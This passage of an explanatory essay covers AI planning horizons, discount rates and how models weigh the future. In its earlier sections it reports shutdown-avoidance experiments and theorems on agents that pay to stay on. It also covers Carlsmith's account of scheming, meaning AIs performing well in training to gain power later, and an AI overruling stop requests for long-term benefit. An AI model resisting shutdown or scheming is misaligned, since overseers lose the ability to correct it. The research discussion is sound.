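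Thorstad thinks the current level of political concern about existential risk needs a correspondingly strong argument, and that nobody has supplied one. Cohen and colleagues could reply that good evidence about these agents may be impossible to get safely. If they are right about testing, a government that waits for proof of danger will get it only by building the dangerous agent. But the same reasoning would make the claim of danger very hard to refute, so the case for a ban has to rest on how plausible the incentives are.

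### What a patient agent will pay to stay on

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks how to design an agent that people can turn off if it misbehaves. The agent should shut down when someone presses a button, not try to influence whether they press it, and otherwise do its job well. He proves three theorems about agents whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions. According to the first, such an agent will try to prevent the button press if it prefers to stay on, and try to cause it if it prefers to be off.

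It would help if the agent didn't care whether its life was short or long, but the second theorem makes this unlikely for a useful agent. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it may find between zero and five of them in either a short life or a long one. To do this well, it has to prefer more facts to fewer when the length of its life is fixed. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most six of them. For example, if it values three facts in a short life exactly as much as two in a long one, then it must prefer three in a long life to three in a short one.

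The third theorem is about patience. Thornley's agent can find 50 facts now and then shut down, or use the same resources to prevent the shutdown and find 101 facts at the next step. An agent with discount factor δ values those later facts at 101δ. The next table shows the most facts it would give up now to stay on. The last column assumes it expects to find 101 facts at every later step, not just the next one, which is worth 101δ / (1 − δ) in total.

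| Discount factor (δ) | To stay on for one more step | To stay on indefinitely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 40 | 67 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 101 |
| 0.9 | 91 | 909 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9,999 |

The last column rises steeply because the cost comes once and the benefit continues, as in the fight-or-share example.

An agent with δ = 0.4 would let people turn it off if it had only one more step to gain. But it would also refuse to give up 50 facts today for 101 tomorrow, which would make it a poor researcher. Thornley thinks developers could try to train impatient agents by rewarding them more for early results than for late ones. However, he warns that any added impatience makes an agent less useful, and that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to influence the shutdown button. Developers would have to make sure that interfering with the button always required the agent to give up more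 than it was willing to.

### Conditional preferences and the cost of indifference

In reply to the first theorem, Thorstad argues that an AI can prefer to stay on in general and still prefer to shut down when people ask it to. He compares this to his dog, who picks up something disgusting on a walk and wants to eat it. When Thorstad asks him to drop it, the dog does, because he now prefers to. Thorstad thinks Thornley's agent is like the dog before he is asked.

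A request to stop also gives the AI information. Suppose an AI expects its work to be worth 10, and then an urgent request to stop leads it to think there is a 5% chance that continuing would cause harm worth −1,000. Continuing is now worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5, so shutting down, which is worth 0, is better. The AI has this reason to stop even if it has no special dislike of interfering with a shutdown button, as long as it cares about the harm and believes that the people who made the request may be right.

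The reply is less convincing for an AI that serves everyone who will ever live. If 10¹⁴ people are still to come, an AI that thought its work raised the chance of a long future by one in a million would value that work at 100 million lives. It might take the request as a sign that it had made a mistake, but it might also decide that the people who made the request were thinking about the next ten years rather than the next million. An AI that served only those people would not have this reason to overrule them.

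Thorstad also examines an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown and kept solving problems in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for OpenAI's o3, but only to 72% for xAI's Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later explained to three models exactly how to comply, and all three complied every time. Thorstad concludes that the instructions were probably unclear. None of these models had a plan that went beyond a list of problems, so the experiment is weaker evidence about long-range goals than about unfinished tasks, which can give an AI a reason to continue even when they are short.

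Another approach is to accept Thornley's theorems but drop one of their conditions. Cullen, Thornley and their colleagues trained agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths while still doing as well as possible within each length. Thorstad objects that this makes the agents less useful. Suppose an agent gets one coin in a short game and 100 if it presses a button to extend the game. An agent that chooses each length half the time collects 50.5 coins on average, while an ordinary agent extends the game and collects 100. Thorstad calls this kind of loss a "safety tax" and doubts that it is justified when the evidence of danger is so limited. For someone who accepts Cohen's argument about testing, accepting the loss may be a reasonable precaution.

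### How training could produce long-range goals

Developers who try to build AI with only short-range goals could end up with AI that has long-range ones. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines how this could happen. It defines an episode as the period over which training directly pushes an AI to care about the consequences of what it does. If developers reward an AI for the gold coins it collects in a ten-minute episode, it may learn to want coins only within those ten minutes, or it may learn to want coins at any time. Both goals can earn the same reward, so the developers may not notice the difference.

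Carlsmith's main reason to expect the second goal is that goals don't normally have a time limit. If someone gives an AI five minutes to solve a maths problem, the AI learns to want the problem solved, and it might still want this in the sixth minute. Evolution is a possible precedent. It has run for only a few billion years, so it could not have rewarded planning further ahead than that, but some humans care about what happens in a trillion years. They came to care by reflecting on a mix of shorter-range desires, and an AI might do the same. Carlsmith doesn't rely heavily on the comparison, because many thoughtful people still care mostly about the near future.

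Training also works against long-range goals whenever they interfere with the task. If the AI spends its five minutes writing a letter that urges future mathematicians to solve the problem, it earns no reward, and training makes this less likely. Developers can look for these goals by offering the AI fewer coins now in exchange for more later, and can then train it to decline. Carlsmith thinks this works best early on, before the AI understands that it is in training. After that, an AI with a long-range goal might decline the offer because declining helps it keep the goal.

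It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a training method makes an AI look. In an experiment that Carlsmith describes, David Krueger and colleagues gave agents a choice each day between taking 1 point and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. The researchers had designed the training to ignore rewards on later days, so the agents should have taken the point. Agents trained with one common method did, but some trained with another, Q-learning, learned to give the points away almost 90% of the time.

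Many developers will still want AI with long-range goals. A company that wants the highest possible profit next year would like an AI that aims for it. The company could train the AI over year-long episodes, which would be very slow, or reward it each day for decisions that look likely to raise next year's profit. Carlsmith thinks both methods make an AI more likely to develop goals that outlast the training period. He also thinks that under the second method, a supervisor who judges by appearances may be unable to tell whether the AI has learned to pursue lasting profit, profit regardless of harm to others, or something else that looks the same today.

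In 2023, he put the chance at about 25% that an AI somewhat more capable than humans, trained with ordinary methods on varied and lengthy tasks, would perform well in training largely to gain power later for itself or other AIs. He calls this scheming, and the estimate is his personal judgment. He also thought that training on shorter tasks might be a fairly simple way to reduce the risk.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

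Carlsmith later co-wrote Claude's constitution, which allows Claude to care about the long term but limits what it may do about it. During the current period of AI development, Anthropic asks Claude to treat not undermining appropriate human oversight as a higher priority than its broader ethical judgment. Claude may voice disagreement and refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it should not deceive people, sabotage their work, or resist being shut down or retrained.

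Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution that defying human control could sometimes be the right thing to do, but it asks Claude not to do so even then, because people cannot yet check an AI's motives and reasoning well enough to know which cases those are. The constitution also says that humanity can get many things wrong in the transition to powerful AI as long as it avoids mistakes it cannot recover from. Anthropic expects to let AIs do more on their own as trust grows, but it urges extreme caution about giving them high-stakes power that nobody could take back. This agrees with the longtermist case against early lock-in, although that case concerns a founder's values rather than an AI's power.

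OpenAI's updated Model Spec of October 2026 has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. A model should serve what people value, within boundaries that OpenAI sets and under human oversight, and it should normally treat their instructions as the clearest sign of what they value. It would help one forester plan an oak wood to 2150 for her great-grandchildren, and help another sell her timber by March.

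The two documents allow for different mistakes. Claude has wider concerns of its own, so it might notice a long-term harm that its user overlooks, but Anthropic then has to rely on Claude to keep its commitment to oversight when those concerns conflict with it. A model that is faithful to its user has less reason to break from oversight, but it gives the future only as much weight as the user does, apart from the harms OpenAI has ruled out.

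### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI leaders argued in public about whether people should ever let superintelligent AI make decisions for them. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Without naming Anthropic, Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said humans should stay in charge. Anthropic answered that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

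Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is close to the one between a long and a short planning horizon. A self-driving car makes life-critical decisions every second, but its plan ends when the passengers get out, and they chose where to go. An AI that governed a country would choose goals for everyone, perhaps for decades. The difficult cases are in between, such as a city that lets one AI set the traffic lights, another approve building permits and a third draft the budget. Each of these is a task, but if officials approve nearly everything the AIs propose, the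 city may in practice have handed over its government without anyone voting to do so.

### Short-sighted users

The main drawback of this position is that an obedient AI will be as short-sighted as the people it obeys. Suppose a coastal town can repair its sea wall for $10 million now, or pay for $40 million of flood damage in twenty years. The council faces an election in two years and asks an AI to find $10 million of savings. An obedient AI would cancel the repair, while one that served the town's future residents would object and might refuse. Even at a discount rate of 3% a year, the damage is equivalent to about $22 million today, so the council is discounting the future far more heavily than most economists would recommend.

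People have always made short-sighted decisions, but AI could let them make many more of them, and faster. They could use it to empty a fishery or run up a public debt more efficiently than with any previous technology. Models may also be short-sighted themselves, which experiments have begun to measure. MacAskill's worry that purely obedient AI would help a dictator is also relevant, because a ruler who wants to stay in power for life has a longer-range but worse plan than most voters.

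### Long-term aims that people set

Defenders of short-range AI reply that people can set the long-term aims and use AI to pursue them one step at a time. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI that cares only about immediate approval, and not about the billion dollars, suggests a next step. The person approves it if it looks sound and then asks for another. The person must be able to recognise a good step, but this is often much easier than thinking of one.

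The council could do the same with its sea wall by asking for a plan that protects the town for a century, having engineers check the design and the costs, and returning to the AI when the wall needs attention. The AI could also mention the $40 million without being asked. An honest forecast takes only a moment and does not require the AI to have plans for the town.

Refusing to do harm is less simple because, as Carlsmith points out, developers want an AI to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb will not go off for ten years. He sees this as one way safety training may push models towards long-range goals. But he allows that a model can care about whether its answer is honest without caring about anything that happens afterwards. A rule against helping to build bombs could work the same way. The AI would refuse the request but would not spend the next ten years making sure nobody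 else built one.

This method depends on people being able to judge each step. They can check a bridge design or a proof, but nobody can wait a century to see whether a hundred-year plan works. An AI whose goal is approval may produce plans that merely look good. Carlsmith considers this a real failure, but a less frightening one than a plan designed to give the AI power. He also accepts that developers who use short-range AI may lose out to competitors who train an AI to pursue the long-term goal directly, and that people could easily turn a capable short-range AI into a long-range one.

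None of this makes the council care about the residents of 2100. If the council wants only to win the next election, a short-range AI will help it do that, and the voters will have to object. If the council does care but approves a bad plan, it can change its mind when the wall starts to crack in thirty years, and the AI it asks for a new design will have no reason to defend the old one.

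## Whose patience should set the weight of the future

An AI that helps a council with its sea wall needs a discount rate to compare money saved this year with flood damage in twenty years, even if its own work takes only an afternoon. People who want AI to serve the living will probably choose a higher rate than people who want it to serve everyone who will ever live, and the living also disagree among themselves about the rate.

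### The Ramsey rule

Economists usually calculate the rate with a formula that bears Frank Ramsey's name:

*r* = ρ + η*g*.

Here *r* is the lowest yearly return that makes it worthwhile to give up consumption now for consumption later. Pure time preference is ρ, *g* is the yearly growth of average consumption, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them when η is 1, and a quarter as much when η is 2.

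Suppose you give up a dollar today so that someone can have 1 + *r* dollars next year. Each of those dollars counts for about ρ less because it comes later, and for about η*g* less because the recipient is richer. You break even when *r* is about ρ + η*g*.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, describes a way to find your own η. Imagine moving money from someone who has £50,000 to someone who has £20,000, with some of it lost on the way. If you would accept losing up to 60%, your η is 1. If you would accept losing up to 84%, it is 2. A high η favours the poor, so it also favours the present if future people will be richer.

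Even an impartial observer can accept the growth term, because it changes the weight given to money, not to people. If your granddaughter will be twice as rich as you, an extra dollar will help her less, but a broken leg will hurt her just as much. If she will be poorer than you, *g* is negative and an extra dollar will help her more.

The risk of extinction is another impartial reason to discount, since a benefit in 2200 is worthless if nobody is alive to enjoy it. At a risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 10% chance of going extinct within a century. Economists often include this risk in ρ, although it has nothing to do with caring less about later people.

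### Stern and Nordhaus

In 2006 the *Stern Review*, a report for the British government led by the economist Nicholas Stern, called for deep and immediate cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, favoured modest cuts at first and sharper ones later. The table below uses the figures Greaves gives for each. The last two columns show how much it would be worth paying today to prevent $1 million of damage.

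| | ρ | η | *g* | *r* | Damage in 100 years | Damage in 200 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 | $62,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1% | 2 | 2% | 5% | $7,600 | $58 |

Stern would pay about 33 times as much as Nordhaus to prevent damage a century away, and more than a thousand times as much to prevent damage two centuries away. Stern's 0.1% accounts only for the risk of extinction, so his pure time preference is zero.

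Most of the gap in this table comes from the growth term. If Nordhaus adopted Stern's ρ and kept his other figures, his rate would fall only to 4.1%, and he would pay $18,000 to prevent the damage in 100 years. (Mogensen's *The only ethical argument for positive δ* puts Nordhaus's ρ at 1.5%, which raises the share of the gap due to pure time preference from a quarter to about a third.) Two people can therefore agree that people count equally no matter when they live and still disagree greatly about climate policy.

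Pure time preference matters more when the damage grows with the economy. In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2006) imagines that scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate that will cost 0.01% of output every year from 2200. When η is 1, the growth of the damage cancels the growth term in the discount rate, leaving only Stern's 0.1% rate of pure time preference. Nordhaus calculated that Stern's method would justify paying 15% of a year's world consumption to remove the wrinkle, and called this absurd. The method actually gives about 8%, and would give only 0.14% if ρ were 1%.

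The payment seems less absurd given that the damage never stops. Over a thousand years, 0.01% of output adds up to a tenth of one year's output. It is much harder to believe that anyone could predict such damage, or that nothing would cancel it in the meantime. These doubts are good reasons to pay less, and an impartial observer can accept them too.

Nordhaus wanted the terms of the formula to fit the returns that people earn on capital. But we can't tell from those returns how impatient people are. If capital earns 5% and consumption grows by 2%, ρ is 3% when η is 1, 1% when η is 2, and zero when η is 2.5. Returns also depend on how much living people save, and people born in 2150 have no influence on that. The rich do most of the saving, and patient people tend to become rich over time.

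### The case against pure time preference

The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick held that, from an impartial point of view, the value of someone's happiness cannot depend on when they live. Ramsey agreed. Although his formula has a place for ρ, he called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Parfit compared distance in time to distance in space. If you carelessly shoot an arrow into a distant wood and wound someone, their distance from you is no excuse.

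Parfit also thought that people often discount for time when they have other reasons, such as uncertainty. Stating those reasons separately is better, because they don't always grow with time. Radioactive waste can be more likely to harm people in 300 years, when its container fails, than in 30.

Greaves adds an argument from Tyler Cowen. Suppose Sarah could live in this century or the next, her life would go better in the next, and nobody else would be affected. Her living later is surely the better outcome. But at a ρ of 1% a year, a century's delay reduces the weight of the later life to 37%, so it would count as worse even if it were twice as good.

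The economist Kenneth Arrow replied that treating all generations equally would demand too much of the present one. He calculated that, under plausible assumptions, it would have to save more than two-thirds of its income. The Ramsey rule shows where such figures come from. In a simple economy where all income is a return on capital, saving a share *s* of income makes consumption grow at *g* = *sr*. If ρ is zero, the rule becomes *r* = η*sr*, so *s* = 1/η. With an η of 1.5, people should save 67% of their income.

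A little pure time preference doesn't solve this problem. If capital earns 5%, a ρ of 1% lowers the saving rate only to 53%, and lowering it to 27% takes a ρ of 3%. An η of 3 would lower it to 33% without giving anyone's welfare less weight. Parfit and Cowen's simpler answer is that we can value future people's welfare equally without having a duty to maximise the total.

### Partiality towards those close to us

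Mogensen offers a better defence of pure time preference (his δ is the rate written ρ above). He cares more about his wife than about other people, but he doesn't think other people have a lower moral status. In the same way, we may care most about our children, somewhat less about our grandchildren, and less again about each later generation. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, criticised Stern for ignoring such reasons, which they traced to David Hume.

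Parfit objected that special relationships make no difference when we inflict grave harm. Mogensen finds this hard to believe. Many people think you may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, but not if the one is your own child.

Parfit's other objection was that kinship cannot justify a constant discount rate. He argued that our descendants should never count for less than living strangers, so the discounting has to slow down and eventually stop. Mogensen accepts this. At a constant 1.5%, a descendant 500 years from now would have a weight of 1/1,710, which would be acceptable only if we also valued one member of our own group more than 1,710 living strangers. Mogensen suggests that the weight should never fall below about 1/500.

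With that minimum, a large future still outweighs the present. Even if each of the 10¹⁴ people in Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate had a weight of only 1/500, together they would count for as much as 200 billion people now, about 24 times the number alive. So the best argument for pure time preference does not make the far future unimportant.

Mogensen suggests that kinship could give the world a single rate, even though each family has different descendants. He imagines two mothers who can only act together. Each has a child who is drowning, a stranger is drowning too, and the mothers can save two of the three. Neither mother has a special reason to save the other's child, but together they have most reason to save both their children. Likewise, everyone now alive may have a shared reason to favour the next generation, which consists of their children. He thinks this could apply to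 global problems such as climate change and the risks of AI.

An AI has no family of its own, so it could favour the next generation only on behalf of the people it serves. It could share the partiality of people alive now if it served only them, but not if it served everyone who will ever live, because the people of 2900 are as close to their own children as we are to ours. Mogensen also thinks morality permits most of this partiality but does not require it, so an AI would have to ask people whether they wanted to favour the next generation.

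People's impatience about their own lives is even weaker evidence. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible* (2019) accepts that if someone wants a pleasure sooner, satisfying that preference counts for something. But this reason doesn't apply to trades between generations, because no single person experiences both sides.

### Two people who differ in patience

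Suppose an AI nevertheless tries to follow people's own discount factors. It makes joint decisions for Ruth, whose yearly factor is 0.9, and Leo, whose factor is 0.5. They share every benefit and enjoy it equally when it comes, and the AI gives them equal weight.

Suppose an AI can get Ruth and Leo a benefit of 10 now or 13 in a year. The later benefit is worth 11.7 to Ruth today, so she would wait, but it is worth only 6.5 to Leo, so he would take the 10. The AI averages their discount factors, 0.9 and 0.5, to get 0.7. It therefore values the later benefit at 13 × 0.7 = 9.1 and takes the 10.

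Now suppose the choice is between 10 in year 10 and 13 in year 11. The average weights are

(0.9¹⁰ + 0.5¹⁰) / 2 ≈ 0.175 and (0.9¹¹ + 0.5¹¹) / 2 ≈ 0.157,

so the 10 is worth 1.75 and the 13 is worth 2.04. The AI plans to wait for the 13. But in year 9, when the 10 is only a year away, the values are 7.0 and 6.9, and the AI changes its plan. Neither Ruth nor Leo has changed their mind about anything.

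If the same choice came up every year, the AI would take the 10 every time, while planning each year to become patient in two years. The next table shows why.

| Delay in years | Combined weight | Ruth's share of it | Factor for one more year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 64% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 76% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 95% | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 99.7% | 0.90 |

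After ten years, Leo's weight has fallen to about a thousandth, so he hardly cares what happens then and Ruth's patience alone determines the factor. This would eventually happen even if the AI gave her much less weight at the start. With 1% of the initial weight, she would have more than half after eight years. If one person discounted at 0.1% a year and the other eight billion people at 3%, that one person would have more than half the weight after about 800 years.

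The far future can still get a low weight overall. At long delays, the combined weight is about half of what Ruth alone would give, and in the larger example it would be tiny. The most patient person decides how to trade the year 3000 against the year 3001, but everyone influences how much to give up today for either.

### The Jackson and Yariv theorem

The reversal is not a peculiarity of these numbers. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that if people have different discount factors, a smooth way of combining their preferences cannot have all three of these properties:

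- It respects unanimity, so if everyone prefers one plan, the group does too.
- It is time consistent, which here means that putting both plans off by the same time never changes which is better.
- It is not dictatorial, meaning that it does not simply follow one member's preferences.

Ruth and Leo's average weights show why. They are 0.7 after one year and 0.53 after two, but a single discount factor would make the second weight the square of the first, which is 0.49. The AI can avoid this mismatch only by using Ruth's weights alone or Leo's alone. Voting doesn't solve the problem either, because majorities can prefer plan A to B, B to C and C to A.

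Jackson and Yariv also asked people in a laboratory to choose for groups whose members had different discount factors. About three-quarters of these planners were more impatient about the present than about later dates, and fewer than 2% were time consistent.

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, replied that a planner can keep a group's plans from reversing by shifting weight towards its more patient members as time passes, in proportion to each person's discount factor. In year 10, Ruth would have 99.7% of the weight and Leo 0.3%, so the AI would keep its plan and wait for the 13. They also pointed out that the laboratory planners made only one-off choices, so nobody saw them abandon a plan.

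Shifting the weights can be fair when the same people are present throughout. In Millner and Heal's example, the twins Ada and Bertha share an inheritance equally. Ada spends most of hers in ten years, while Bertha saves. A planner who then gave them equal weight again would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada, which seems unfair because Ada has already enjoyed spending most of her share.

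Shifting weight toward patient citizens over time is harder to defend between generations. Suppose a country finds oil that will last for centuries, and its AI starts shifting the weights on the date of the discovery. A century later, impatient citizens would have almost no say, even though they never enjoyed the early spending that impatient citizens before them had wanted. Millner and Heal expect that each generation would in practice weigh its own members' views afresh, which could reverse earlier plans.

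### Planners who also count future generations

The Jackson and Yariv theorem covers only the preferences of people present at the start. Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, added later generations. In their model, each person lives for one period, cares to some degree about what happens later, and has a child with the same tastes and patience. The planner must agree with any preference that all present and future people share, and must give each of them some weight. Under these conditions, a planner can have a constant discount factor without being dictatorial.

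However, Feng and Ke proved that if people discount at constant rates and have identical tastes, the planner must be more patient than the least patient person. If their tastes differ enough that no one's are a mixture of the others', the planner must be more patient than the most patient person. For Ruth and Leo, the planner's discount factor would have to be above 0.5 in the first case and above 0.9 in the second.

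The proof of the second result is short. Suppose Ruth wants forests and Leo wants roads, and the planner gives Ruth's taste a weight of λ in the first period. With a constant factor δ, her taste must have a weight of λδ in the second. Ruth's own concern for the second period supplies 0.9λ of this. Her child, who is alive then, must also have some weight, so

λδ = 0.9λ + the child's weight,

which is possible only if δ is above 0.9. The same reasoning gives a minimum of 0.5 for Leo's taste, and the planner has to satisfy both. If everyone had the same taste, extra weight for Leo's descendants could make up for a shortage on Ruth's side, which is why the minimum is lower.

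Feng and Ke conclude that a discount rate close to zero, like Stern's, is justifiable. Among eight billion people, there is probably someone who hardly discounts at all, and the planner would have to be even more patient than that person. This gives one unusual person surprising influence. The minimum patience required of the planner also jumps from that of the least patient person to that of the most patient as soon as tastes differ even slightly, and it is hard to see why such a small difference should matter so much morally.

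The conclusion depends mostly on the planner's initial decision to count future people. Someone who thinks an AI should serve only the living can reject that premise and still accept the theorem. The model also has the same number of people in every generation whatever the planner does, so it does not address people who may never exist.

### What follows for an AI that serves humanity

Developers cannot find humanity's discount rate by averaging everyone's patience. Jackson and Yariv's theorem implies that an AI told to serve the living at a constant discount rate of 2% would either follow one person's preferences or sometimes reject a plan that everyone alive preferred. If the AI instead averaged the weights people give the future, and recalculated that average each year, it could keep postponing a sacrifice it had always planned to make.

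This doesn't mean the AI should adopt the most patient person's view. Ruth's view dominates at long delays partly because the AI gives her and Leo equal weight in today's terms. It could instead ask how much each would need in year 10 to give up 1 now. Ruth would need about 2.9 and Leo 1,024, an average of 513. Averaging their weights, as before, implies that only 5.7 would be needed. Greaves describes the same problem when economists are unsure which discount rate is correct. Martin Weitzman averaged the weights and found that the effective rate approaches the lowest possible rate in the long run, while Christian Gollier averaged future values and found that it approaches the highest.

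The theorems also don't require an AI to hold people to a plan. An AI that refused to let Ruth and Leo change course in year 9 would be consistent, but it would also resist correction. Mogensen argues that consistency is a reasonable demand on one person but not on a society, whose later members are different people with different loyalties. People who want to bind themselves can do so openly, for example by paying into a fund that a later parliament can spend only after a public vote. The AI could tell them that they will probably be tempted to spend it early, and leave the vote to them.

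## How current AI models weigh the present against the future

People already ask AI models about pensions, loans and public policy. The answers imply some view of how much future benefits are worth, whether or not a developer chose that view. Researchers have tried to measure it, mostly by offering models hypothetical money. Their tests cover periods from a few days to about fifty years, so they don't show how a model would weigh a benefit today against one in the year 3000.

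### Money now or money later

In early 2025, researchers asked GPT-4o to choose between $1,000 now and a sum of $500 to $30,000 paid one to sixty months later. For each delay, they worked out which later sum the model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that sum was $2,000, money at that delay had a weight of one half.

With a constant discount factor, the weights would have shrunk by the same proportion every month. Instead they closely followed a hyperbolic curve, which falls quickly at first and then more slowly. In its simplest form, a benefit after a delay *D* has the weight

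1 / (1 + *kD*),

where a higher *k* means less patience. People tend to discount in this way too. The hyperbolic curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones, though the researchers left out models whose answers were too inconsistent to produce a curve.

With hyperbolic discounting, a model's choice can change as the payments get closer. Suppose *k* is 0.1 a month and the model chooses between $1,000 now and $1,080 next month. The $1,080 is worth about $982 today, so the model takes the $1,000. If both payments are five years further away, the $1,000 is worth $143 today and the $1,080 is worth $152, so the model chooses the $1,080, but it will switch to the $1,000 when the five years are up.

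The AI that averaged Ruth's and Leo's patience had the same problem, and averaging might also explain GPT-4o's curve. If many people each discount at a constant rate, and most of the rates are low but a few are high, the average of the weights they give to future outcomes can be exactly hyperbolic. A model trained on many people's writing may have learned such an average, but this is only a guess.

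The hyperbolic shape alone doesn't show that larger models care considerably about the future, though the researchers took it as a sign that they do. With *k* at 0.1 a month, a benefit five years away has a weight of 14%, compared with 86% at a constant discount rate of 3% a year. Over long enough periods, the hyperbolic curve gives the future more weight, about 0.17% compared with 0.00004% at 500 years. But the questions stopped at five years, so we can't tell from the answers whether GPT-4o would follow the same curve that far.

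In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave models a 27-question test that psychologists use to estimate people's *k*, measured per day. The next table uses the resulting estimates to show what $100 received later would be worth today.

| | *k* per day | $100 in 30 days | $100 in 160 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
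| Heroin patients | 0.025 | $57 | $20 |
| Other people | 0.013 | $72 | $32 |
| Qwen3-4B, a small open model | 0.0025 | $93 | $71 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.0016 | $95 | $80 |

On this test the models look much more patient than people. But when the researchers kept changing the later sum until Qwen3-4B switched its answer, its average *k* was 0.076, about thirty times the figure from the questionnaire. The model became even less patient when asked to reason in writing first, preferring $31 today to $620 in a week. When the later sum was $85, it had mentioned the risk of inflation, which would have to be extraordinary to matter within seven days. A larger model, playing someone with a history of heroin use, chose $54 in 117 days over $54 today because waiting might help with impulse control.

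The problem extends beyond these small models. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also tested choices between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones. A consistent decision maker should become more willing to wait as the reward for waiting rises, and less willing as the delay grows. Most models did not follow this pattern, including several that reason at length before answering. A single discount rate for such a model would be an average of inconsistent answers.

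### Choices with a deadline

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested 30 models on a choice between an investment that paid $20,000 in six months and one that paid between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years. When the investor needs the money within two years, the first option is the right answer because only it pays out in time.

With deadlines of one to five years, a version of Qwen3-4B chose the ten-year option about half the time because it nearly always picked whichever option came first in the question. The best models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the right answer at least 95% of the time.

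The researchers think the Claude models reached these answers with a crude rule of choosing the early payment for any deadline under ten years. That rule gives the correct answer because the larger payment arrives in year ten, so the results don't show whether the models used the rule or actually reasoned about the payments. Longer deadlines are more informative. At 20 and 50 years, some smaller Claude models' choices began to depend on the order of the options, while Opus 4.7 still chose the larger payment at least 97% of the time.

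When the question gave no deadline, Opus 4.7 chose the ten-year option 94% of the time and GPT-5.4 chose it 88% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 94% of the time when the option came second and 17% when it came first, so its choices reflected the order of the options much more than a preference about time.

Even the consistent answers provide little evidence about the discount rates that economists argue over. Turning $20,000 into $100,000 over nine and a half years takes a return of about 18% a year, and reaching $300,000 takes 33%. Someone using Stern's discount rate of 1.4% or Nordhaus's 5% would wait for the larger payment every time. The test can identify a very impatient model, but it can't show whether a patient one would give people living in 2200 a large weight or almost none.

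### Changing a model's patience

How much a model discounts the future can also depend on a single sentence in its instructions. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) offered 12 models choices such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. It told the models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented and compared the discount factors implied by their answers. The largest possible difference was 0.33, between factors of 0.62 and 0.95.

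Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both built to reason before answering, came close to that difference. Some of the others gave the same answer whatever the instruction, and GPT-4o sometimes favoured earlier rewards more strongly when told to be future-oriented. The two responsive models favoured later rewards when they played a finance minister and earlier ones when they played someone living through a disaster. They also tended to favour later rewards when told to act as an AI. None of the 12 models adjusted its answers to whether the person lived in Iran, Europe or the United States.

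The amounts were tiny, and the highest discount factor, 0.95, seems to correspond to waiting four weeks to get 20 cents instead of 19. Someone who discounts at 3% a year and someone who discounts at 0.1% a year would both score 0.95.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for the layers inside a language model that affect how it weighs the present against the future. They studied a version of Qwen3-4B, which processes text through a series of 36 layers. They copied internal activity from a run with one time horizon into a run with another, and recorded the layers at which this changed the model's choice. This and several other methods pointed to the upper half of the network, especially layer 24, where the model combines information from earlier words.

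They then added a pattern associated with long-term choices to the model's activity as it ran. At the best setting, the odds that it favoured a long-term answer over a short-term one rose about 3.4-fold, which would turn an even chance into 77%. Its free-form answers also focused less on dealing with emergencies and more on planning. Adding the pattern slightly more strongly made the writing worse.

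So far this result comes from one small model, tested mostly on financial choices. If it holds in larger models, developers could monitor or adjust an AI's patience without relying on its answers to questionnaires. The same layers also carry information about whether the model's earlier reasoning was sound, so changing them may affect more than patience.

### Voting as a delegate or a trustee

Choices about money don't show how a model would represent someone. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways a model could vote on a person's behalf. The model could act as a delegate and vote as the person would, or act as a trustee and vote for what it judges to be in the person's interest, as Edmund Burke thought members of parliament should.

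The researchers had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans: 39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku then voted on 15 policies on each person's behalf. Experts largely agree about five of the policies, such as vaccinating schoolchildren and cutting carbon emissions. The other ten, on issues such as immigration and abortion, are contested. Each policy also had a version that took the opposite side.

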